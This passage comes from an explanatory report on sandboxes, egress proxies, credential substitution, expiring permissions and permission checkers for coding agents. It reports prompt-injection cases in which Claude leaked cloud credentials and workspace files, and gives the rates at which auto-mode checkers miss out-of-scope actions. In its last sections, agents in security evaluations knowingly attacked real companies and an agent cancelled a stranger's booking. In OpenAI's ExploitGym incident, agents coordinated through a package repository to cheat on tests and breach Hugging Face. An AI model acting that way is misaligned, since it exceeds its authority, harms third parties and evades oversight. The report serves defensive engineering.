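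In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) applies this division to a developer's own computer. In what he calls the external-sandbox pattern, Claude Code, Codex or the open-source harness Pi runs on the host but sends its commands to a separate sandbox server on the same machine. The server runs them in a Linux system that can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows. Willison chose this pattern over running agents inside the sandbox, the approach Fly's hosted Sprites use, because it prevents an agent from modifying itself or its immediate surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit.

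Willison built three prototypes with the AI lab Prime Radiant. One runs Linux in a processor emulator written for the web, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses the QEMU virtual machine program. The prototypes all accept the same requests, so each works with any of the three harnesses. The user has to redirect the harness's file tools as well as its shell. Willison's example for Pi turns off the built-in tools, which would otherwise run on the host, and replaces them with versions that use the sandbox. He designed the pattern partly for smaller models, including ones that run locally, because he expects them to make more mistakes and be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

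### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and report suspicious behaviour. On a Linux host, this software can observe the processes in a container because the host's kernel runs them, but it cannot observe those in a virtual machine. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why they could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. They could not because their software detected the whole virtual machine as a single process.

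Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A company could install its monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to turn the software off.

Records kept outside the virtual machine can show some of what happens inside it. Docker Sandboxes lists the internet domains that a sandbox has contacted, which none of the other four microVM tools that Prasakis tested could do. A harness on the host can also record every command it sends. But if a command runs the test suite, that record does not show which programs the suite started or which files they changed.

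### Start-up time, memory and setup

Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for a Daytona container and 150 for an E2B microVM. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says only that start-up takes less than a second on Modal, a hosting company that uses gVisor. If a harness starts one environment per session, a difference of 60 milliseconds hardly matters. Starting a new E2B microVM for each of 300 commands would take 45 seconds in total, compared with 1.5 seconds for Wang and Zheng's Sandlock.

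Sandboxes can also slow programs after start-up. Anthropic rates the performance overhead of process sandboxes as very low, containers as low, gVisor as medium to high and virtual machines as high. gVisor's Sentry handles every system call, so gVisor is likely to slow a build that opens thousands of files more than a long calculation.

A virtual machine also needs its own memory. In the tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the E2B and Microsandbox machines each had about half a gigabyte by default, while Arrakis had about 19 gigabytes. OpenAI gives its hosted sandboxes two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory by default, and offers up to four processors and 16 gigabytes.

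Some work cannot be done inside a virtual machine. Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to test a microVM tool in Claude Code's web environment. That environment is a microVM and cannot run another one, so the agent moved the tests to a GitHub server.

Setup may put off more developers than speed does. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were using any sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had struggled with network connections, eight with recreating their tools and settings, and seven with sharing files. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, so the figures may not represent developers in general.

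Prasakis then checked five microVM tools for 23 features related to these difficulties. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each had 19, while the other three had 12. He built SideKernel and chose the tests, so its score deserves some caution. SideKernel is convenient partly because it reconnects the sandbox to the host. For example, when a program in the microVM opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service to the host.

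## Controlling network access and credentials

A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host's files, but commands inside it can still send the workspace to anyone. Anthropic warns that any setup allowing outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read. Sandboxes therefore control connections separately from files, usually by forcing outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that receives each request and either forwards or refuses it.

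### One request through the proxy

Suppose the model asks to install a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. With Claude Code's sandbox on, Anthropic's documentation describes roughly this path:

1. The package manager has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to anything except the proxy.
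2. Claude Code has set environment variables that hold the proxy's address, so the package manager sends its request there. The proxy runs on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the host name in the request with the user's allowlist, which starts empty, and with a list of forbidden domains.
4. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine. Otherwise it connects.
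5. If the name is on neither list, the command waits while the user decides. The user can refuse, allow the host for the session, or allow it permanently.

When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code adds the blocked host's name to the command's output. The model therefore gets a clearer explanation than it does for a blocked file write, which looks like an ordinary error.

For unattended work, Claude Code has a strict setting that refuses every unlisted host without asking. It matters most when the user has turned off permission prompts. In that mode, commands can reach almost any host, even with an empty allowlist, unless the strict setting or an administrator's equivalent is on.

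Some programs ignore the proxy variables. Most database drivers, for example, open their own connections, so they fail inside the sandbox even if the user has allowed the host. Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits. A developer whose tests need a remote database may therefore end up with much less protection than they would expect from the allowlist.

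Codex commands start with no network access, which prevents Codex from completing some tasks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two switches, one that turns on the network for commands and one that sends their traffic through a filtering proxy. Turning on only the first gives every command unrestricted network access. With both on, commands can reach only the outside hosts the user has added. OpenAI (2026) says that inside the company, Codex can reach expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published settings allow OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login service, and block the text-sharing site Pastebin.

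Docker Sandboxes has used a looser default. Docker's *Network policies*, which covers an early experimental version, describes a default policy that permits the whole public internet and blocks mainly private networks and the user's own machine. Docker called this policy "allowlist mode" and called the stricter one, which refuses everything unlisted, "denylist mode". These names reverse the usual meanings, so a user who chose "allowlist mode" expecting the stricter policy would have got the looser one.

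The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends checking before each run that the sandbox enforces its network policy. This is a sensible precaution because companies have tested agents in environments they wrongly believed were offline.

### Why file and network limits need each other

A command that can read a private key and reach any server can leak the key in a single request. Claude Code and Codex let commands read most files by default, so they rely mainly on network rules to keep those files private.

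Network limits also depend on file limits, because network limits apply only to commands run inside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users turn off its file limits while keeping its network limits, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then edit Claude Code's own settings to give later commands wider access.

A small exception on one side can have the same effect. Suppose a user makes a folder of installed programs writable so that a build can add a tool. A sandboxed command could then replace one of those programs, and the replacement would have the user's full network access the next time the user ran it from an ordinary terminal, even though the network policy had not changed.

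### An instruction that came through the user

In February 2026, during a controlled internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee ran the prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

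All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked but are weak evidence of how often another would. Even so, the 96% success rate is far above the roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The two figures come from different tests, but the attack in this exercise was especially hard to detect because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user intends, so they can catch a web page that tells the agent to do something the user never asked for, but here they had nothing out of place to catch. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

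A limit in the environment applies regardless of who gave the instruction. Claude could not have sent the credentials if the file had been unreadable or if a proxy had blocked the outgoing request. Anthropic concludes that only such limits hold in this kind of case.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings might not have stopped the attack, because it lets commands read credential files and asks the user whether to allow a connection to an unfamiliar address. The user had just accepted the whole script as a colleague's request and might well have approved the connection too. A strict allowlist, or a rule that hides the credential file, doesn't depend on the deceived user's decision.

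When Anthropic's staff later shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and could pick it up. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if one did.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Codex cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's servers, lets setup scripts use secrets and the internet to install what the project needs. It deletes the secrets from the environment before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This is simple, but it rules out tasks that require the agent itself to log in to something.

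Credential substitution lets an agent use a secret without holding it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a user of Docker Sandboxes stores a GitHub token in the host's keychain, and programs in the sandbox see only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. When a command sends a request to GitHub, the proxy on the host matches the address, fetches the real token, writes it into the request's login header and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. If an attacker tricks the agent into sending the placeholder somewhere else, the recipient gets only the placeholder, which is useless to them.

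Credential substitution works regardless of which model wrote the command. Docker's built-in list covers eleven services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the model marketplace OpenRouter. Willison describes the same method in a hosted sandbox from Deno and a tool from Fly, and his own sandbox servers include it.

The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can insert the secret. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name without decrypting the contents, so replacing a placeholder with the secret requires an experimental setting. If the user forgets that setting, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails without exposing the secret. Anthropic documents two less safe defaults. If the user names no destination for a secret, the proxy will insert it in requests to every host in the user's list of allowed domains. On Linux, if the user supplies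 a pattern to locate the secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file.

A project's own settings file cannot turn on substitution, because substitution lets the proxy send a real credential to some address, and a newly downloaded project may contain settings written by an attacker.

A secret can also return to the sandbox in a service's reply. For example, an error message might repeat the request's headers. For secrets the user has defined individually, Docker checks replies and masks any matching text, including several encoded forms. It cannot recognise every way a service might transform a secret, and it does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous exchanges. Docker also lets an agent configuration opt out of placeholders for some logins, which puts the real token in the sandbox.

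GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents as automated jobs, use the same separation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes running the agent in one container, keeping the model provider's token in a separate proxy container, and keeping the GitHub token in a third container that runs GitHub's tools. GitHub has to trust the firewall, the model proxy and the gateway that starts the tool containers, since these have more privileges than the agent. GitHub also acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository even when they hold no secrets.

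Substitution prevents the theft of credentials but not their misuse. If PocketOS had stored its Railway token behind a placeholder and approved Railway's address, the proxy would still have attached the real token to the agent's deletion request and forwarded it.

### An approved domain and someone else's account

Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, the address for Anthropic's models, because the product could not work without it. An outside researcher reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal a user's files. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

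Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", but also names its custom allowlist proxy as the part that failed. Both descriptions make sense because the proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule covered only where the data went, not whose account received it.

Giving the agent placeholders instead of the user's real secrets might not have helped, because the attacker supplied a different key. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would have passed that key through unchanged. A proxy that overwrites the login header on every request to a provider, as Docker describes for its built-in services, should have sent the files to the user's own account instead.

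Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its models' address. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because requests can be identified as Cowork's only there. On Anthropic's servers, they look like requests from any other customer. Because of this location, an agent that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

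Anthropic now considers each entry in an allowlist a "capability grant", meaning that a user who allows a domain also allows every function reachable there. It previously thought of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing the address for its models had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

Short allowlists can be less restrictive than they look. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset of about 70 domains that Codex cloud users can allow for downloading dependencies. It includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, all of which host much more than packages. Anthropic and Docker both warn that an agent could leak data through a domain as broad as GitHub's. They also warn that a filter based on host names can miss traffic that names an allowed host but goes to a different one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can catch this, but Docker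 says some applications don't work with such a proxy. For those, Docker offered a bypass mode in which the proxy could neither read the traffic nor insert credentials.

### Access to a service and authority over what it holds

In August 2026, an Australian consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class, though nobody had asked it to. The gym's booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. CoSAI uses the case to distinguish access from authority. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, which it needed for the job, but no authority over another customer's booking. A sandbox could have blocked the whole booking system, but then the agent could not have booked the class.

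CoSAI argues that a permission should specify who is acting, what they are doing, which resource it affects and under what conditions. For example, "may use the booking system" would become "may cancel this customer's own bookings". CoSAI wants the credential to include that limit and something outside the agent to check it on every call. In the gym's case, the booking system was the natural place for the check because it had a record of who owned each reservation. An ordinary egress proxy would have checked only that the request was going to an approved host.

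A proxy that can parse requests can still limit some actions. Codex cloud can restrict an approved domain to HTTP methods meant for reading, which would let an agent download a package but block ordinary uploads. However, a read request can still carry data in its URL. The rule also would not have worked for Cowork, because a normal request to the model uses the same method as an upload.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a more precise check in the web version of Claude Code. The Git program in the sandbox uses a limited credential to authenticate to a proxy. The proxy checks each operation, for instance confirming that a push goes only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the user's real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

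In Agentic Workflows, GitHub gives agents read access by default and checks every write before it takes effect. These checks resemble Sandlock's preview of local changes, but they cover changes to a remote service.

### Permissions that expire

Permissions can also be limited in time. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives each Cowork session its own token with reduced rights. That token can be cancelled without logging the user out everywhere. CoSAI recommends generating secrets for each task and revoking them automatically when it ends. It also recommends that an agent handing part of a job to another agent give it the same rights or fewer.

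If the token used in the PocketOS deletion had expired after its original task, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But the deletion took only seconds, so even a very short lifetime would not have helped if the token had still been valid, and the token also needed narrower rights.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested expiry within a single coding task. His program, PORTICO, stands between the model and its tools and enforces a written contract for each task. In his main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another:

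1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for the second file. PORTICO finds that the contract allows this and issues a temporary handle, a reference that permits specified operations on that file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, PORTICO refuses before anything changes.

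PORTICO accepts only evidence from trusted sources, such as the result of a test it launched itself or a decision by an authenticated person. So the model cannot extend its access by claiming it needs more time, or end a stage by reporting it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six further tests, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a misleading instruction to reuse an old permission to change a file, alter Git data or send a network request. PORTICO blocked all six actions, and the other version carried them out.

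These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work, because the tests deliberately provoked the reuse. The comparison version also had no way to refuse that reuse. PORTICO can restrict only the tool calls that pass through it, so it would not limit a shell command that bypassed it.

The restrictions reduced task completion. In a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. When agents could not ask for additional permissions, they completed only 21%. A smaller supplementary test on real software projects better isolates the effect of revoking permissions. Agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no way to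 restore it, and some models did not ask for it again.

Someone also has to write the contracts. If a contract grants access to the wrong file, PORTICO will allow that access, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long good contracts take to write. Claude Code's auto mode can grant temporary network access without a contract. The model lists the extra hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. However, the second model can misjudge what the command will do.

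## Deciding who may approve exceptions

A sandbox strict enough to be useful will sometimes block work that the user wants, such as a test that needs a remote database. The harness can then refuse the action or seek approval from the user or a second model. The choice matters because an approval in Claude Code or Codex can let the whole command run outside the sandbox, rather than just opening one file or connection.

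### Refusing, asking the user or asking a second model

The simplest option is to refuse all exceptions. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies every tool call that would normally prompt for permission. Anthropic suggests it for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer. Codex can also run without approval prompts, leaving the agent to do what it can within its limits. But OpenAI lets users combine this setting with any sandbox mode, including full access, which has no boundary to enforce. Users can also have Codex refuse only some kinds of request, such as requests to leave the sandbox, and answer the rest themselves.

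A permission prompt leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task is for, but the agent has to wait for an answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a Codex feature that gives this decision to a separate reviewer agent. The main agent stays in the same sandbox, and the reviewer considers its requests to act outside it. OpenAI reports that sessions with auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

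Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, works with or without a sandbox. Without one, the second model's judgement may be the main safeguard.

### How an exception leaves the sandbox

Suppose a sandboxed command in Claude Code fails because it cannot reach a database. The exception works like this:

1. Claude Code prompts the model to analyse the failure.
2. The model may submit the command again with a parameter that asks to run it without the sandbox.
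3. The request goes through the normal permission process, so the user or auto mode's second model decides.
4. If the answer is yes, the command runs with the user's ordinary access to files and the network.

If the user turns this route off, Claude Code ignores the parameter, and only commands that the user has listed in advance run outside the sandbox.

Codex users can write standing rules that let commands that start with certain text run outside the sandbox. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command that starts with `python`. A Python program can do almost anything its user can, so under such a rule an agent could do most of its work outside the sandbox.

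The first version of Anthropic's Cowork had no way for users to approve exceptions, so a tired user could not approve one by mistake. But with a fixed boundary, a task that needs anything beyond it fails until someone changes the boundary.

### What approval rates can show

In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone cannot establish approval fatigue, although Anthropic interprets these numbers as a sign of it. If one prompt in 1,000 proposed a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts and a user who never read them would approve 100%. OpenAI's reviewer agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, and OpenAI doesn't take that as a sign of carelessness.

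Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the model presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure measures interruptions, not harmful actions. The remaining prompts probably deserve more attention, since many concern the sandbox's boundary.

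Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. It cannot tell from its data whether this shift makes users safer. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

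*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports it examines. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports cover only problems, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes no trouble.

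More careful reading would not always help, because the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that prompting the reviewer more often can reduce safety. This result comes from a model, and there is little direct research on the people involved. In October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

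The best evidence on human attention comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

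### What the checker in auto mode sees

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the second model, which this section calls the checker, fits into the agent's loop:

1. Claude Code allows read-only actions and ordinary edits to project files without consulting the checker. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits through version control.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the checker.
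3. The checker first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or tool outputs, so those explanations cannot influence its decision, and malicious text in a file or web page cannot reach it directly. But the checker also lacks any facts that appear only in tool outputs. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the checker may be unable to determine whose job it is.

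Anthropic reports that auto mode's checker catches about 83% of overeager actions. This figure comes from only 52 real cases in Anthropic employees' sessions, of which the checker missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checker also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Its quick first decision alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

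In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to overwrite the branch's history. The deletion of `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' example poses the same difficulty. Auto mode's current rules require the checker to block actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, but it would still have to decide whether a request to tidy the folder covered that file.

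### A stress test with unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with deliberately unclear limits. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or old branches. Each task had a fixed set of permitted targets among similar ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, and auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of those 142, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the checker does not examine. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the checker missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

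The unchecked edits mattered so much because the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files inside the project. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the list directly. Editing a local list would not cancel a job on many real systems, although it could matter in projects whose files define running infrastructure. The 70.3% figure is therefore a better guide to the checker's judgement than the 81.0% figure.

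Ji and colleagues caution that neither rate is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from accidental overreach in ordinary work. But auto mode helped little on the tasks they tested. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The checker normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the results from Ji and colleagues apply to an earlier version.

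In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic gave auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 it would have allowed, testers stopped six and approved the other 110. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easier to judge than the borderline cases in Ji and colleagues' test. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation.

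Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Without permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The review step made a larger difference in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version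 of auto-review.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. He advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, and Willison agreed. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Stating what the agent may change

A permission checker cannot enforce a limit that nobody has stated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, the harness from Alibaba's Qwen team. The results for each harness, published in November 2026, cover the 128 tasks from Ji and colleagues' benchmark.

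With the original requests, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of permitted actions than of out-of-scope ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. The checkers erred mainly because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. In one request, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say that it could delete only the user's own files. Since Ji and colleagues used the same tasks, unstated rules probably explain many of the misses in their test too.

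Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. The added sentence is only text, so it guides the agent and the checker but doesn't enforce anything.

They tested the effect in two ways. First, they gave the checkers the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement, but did not execute the actions. Then they reran all 128 tasks in each harness so that the agent could also read the statement. In the table, the first two columns of results come from the recorded actions and the last two from complete runs.

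| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Tasks ending with out-of-scope changes | Tasks ending in the correct state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 13 → 0 | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 54 → 0 | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 24 → 0 | 21% → 49% |

The starting rates differ slightly from those in the original runs because a checker's decisions can vary even when the actions are the same. Given the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

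Correct final states increased less for Qwen Code because its agent often tried to write to memory files, was denied, and left the task incomplete. Its remaining failures therefore don't show that it went beyond the stated scope, and none of its 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change.

The complete reruns cannot show how many violations the checkers would miss. The miss rate is:

miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions

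In all 384 reruns, the agents proposed no action that Yang and colleagues labelled out of scope. The good outcomes therefore show that the agents followed the statement, but they don't measure how well the checkers catch violations. Only the recorded actions test that, and the checkers still approved between 8% and 26% of the violations in them when the scope was spelled out.

Some of these misses happened because the checker could not see relevant information. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a common checking procedure, stating the scope reduced the combined miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%. Tool outputs did not help without a stated scope, leaving the miss rate at 62%. To judge a command that cancels a job by number, the checker needs both the rule about ownership and the earlier output that shows who owns the job. Auto mode's local checker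 does not read tool outputs, because Anthropic wants to keep malicious text away from it.

Codex had a different problem. Its checker sometimes approved actions even after identifying that the user had not authorised them. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

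Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem of unstated scope. Misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from ten to one in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked many more legitimate actions.

Real users are unlikely to do as well as the table suggests. Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the benchmark's reference answers, so the statements were complete and correct. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements, or measure how much work it would take users to write a scope statement.

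## What published incidents show about failed containment

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents had left test environments that should have been offline and broken into other organisations' computers. The agents were taking security tests that required them to attack something, and the developers had turned off safeguards that come with the public models. Few developers give a coding agent work like that, but the environments failed for reasons that could affect any agent, such as a connection that someone had left open.

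### Open connections at Anthropic

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve secret data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Claude should have been able to reach only the practice network, and the prompt told it that it had no internet access, but the internet connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed it at the time.

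Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own only after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its security evaluations on the first day of the review and had found three incidents by the second, the earliest from April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

In the first incident, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security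 company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that this new target was real.

The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse, because Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first gave this as the main explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) retracted much of that account. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points inside the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only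 when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

A more accurate prompt would therefore probably not have stopped Mythos 5. It might have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An environment without a connection would have stopped both, and Anthropic believes that the isolation it had intended would have prevented all of the incidents. The company has since hardened its test environments, extended its monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

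### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, each agent worked in its own container with no direct route to the internet. This design was meant to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic and record each model's network activity.

The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a package repository that could fetch packages from outside on their behalf. Many workloads used this service with the same login. The service undermined the isolation because it had internet access, which the containers lacked, and because agents could leave text in it that other agents could read.

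OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package repository Artifactory between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so the agents could see one another's downloads before any of them had tried to communicate. The permissions needed to install a package were also enough to leave a message.

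Many of these agents had impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI says they searched for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They obtained live credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used a customer's account at a second company, and an application that a customer of the hosting company Modal had left open to anyone. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

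### Alarms before and after the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | No action given |
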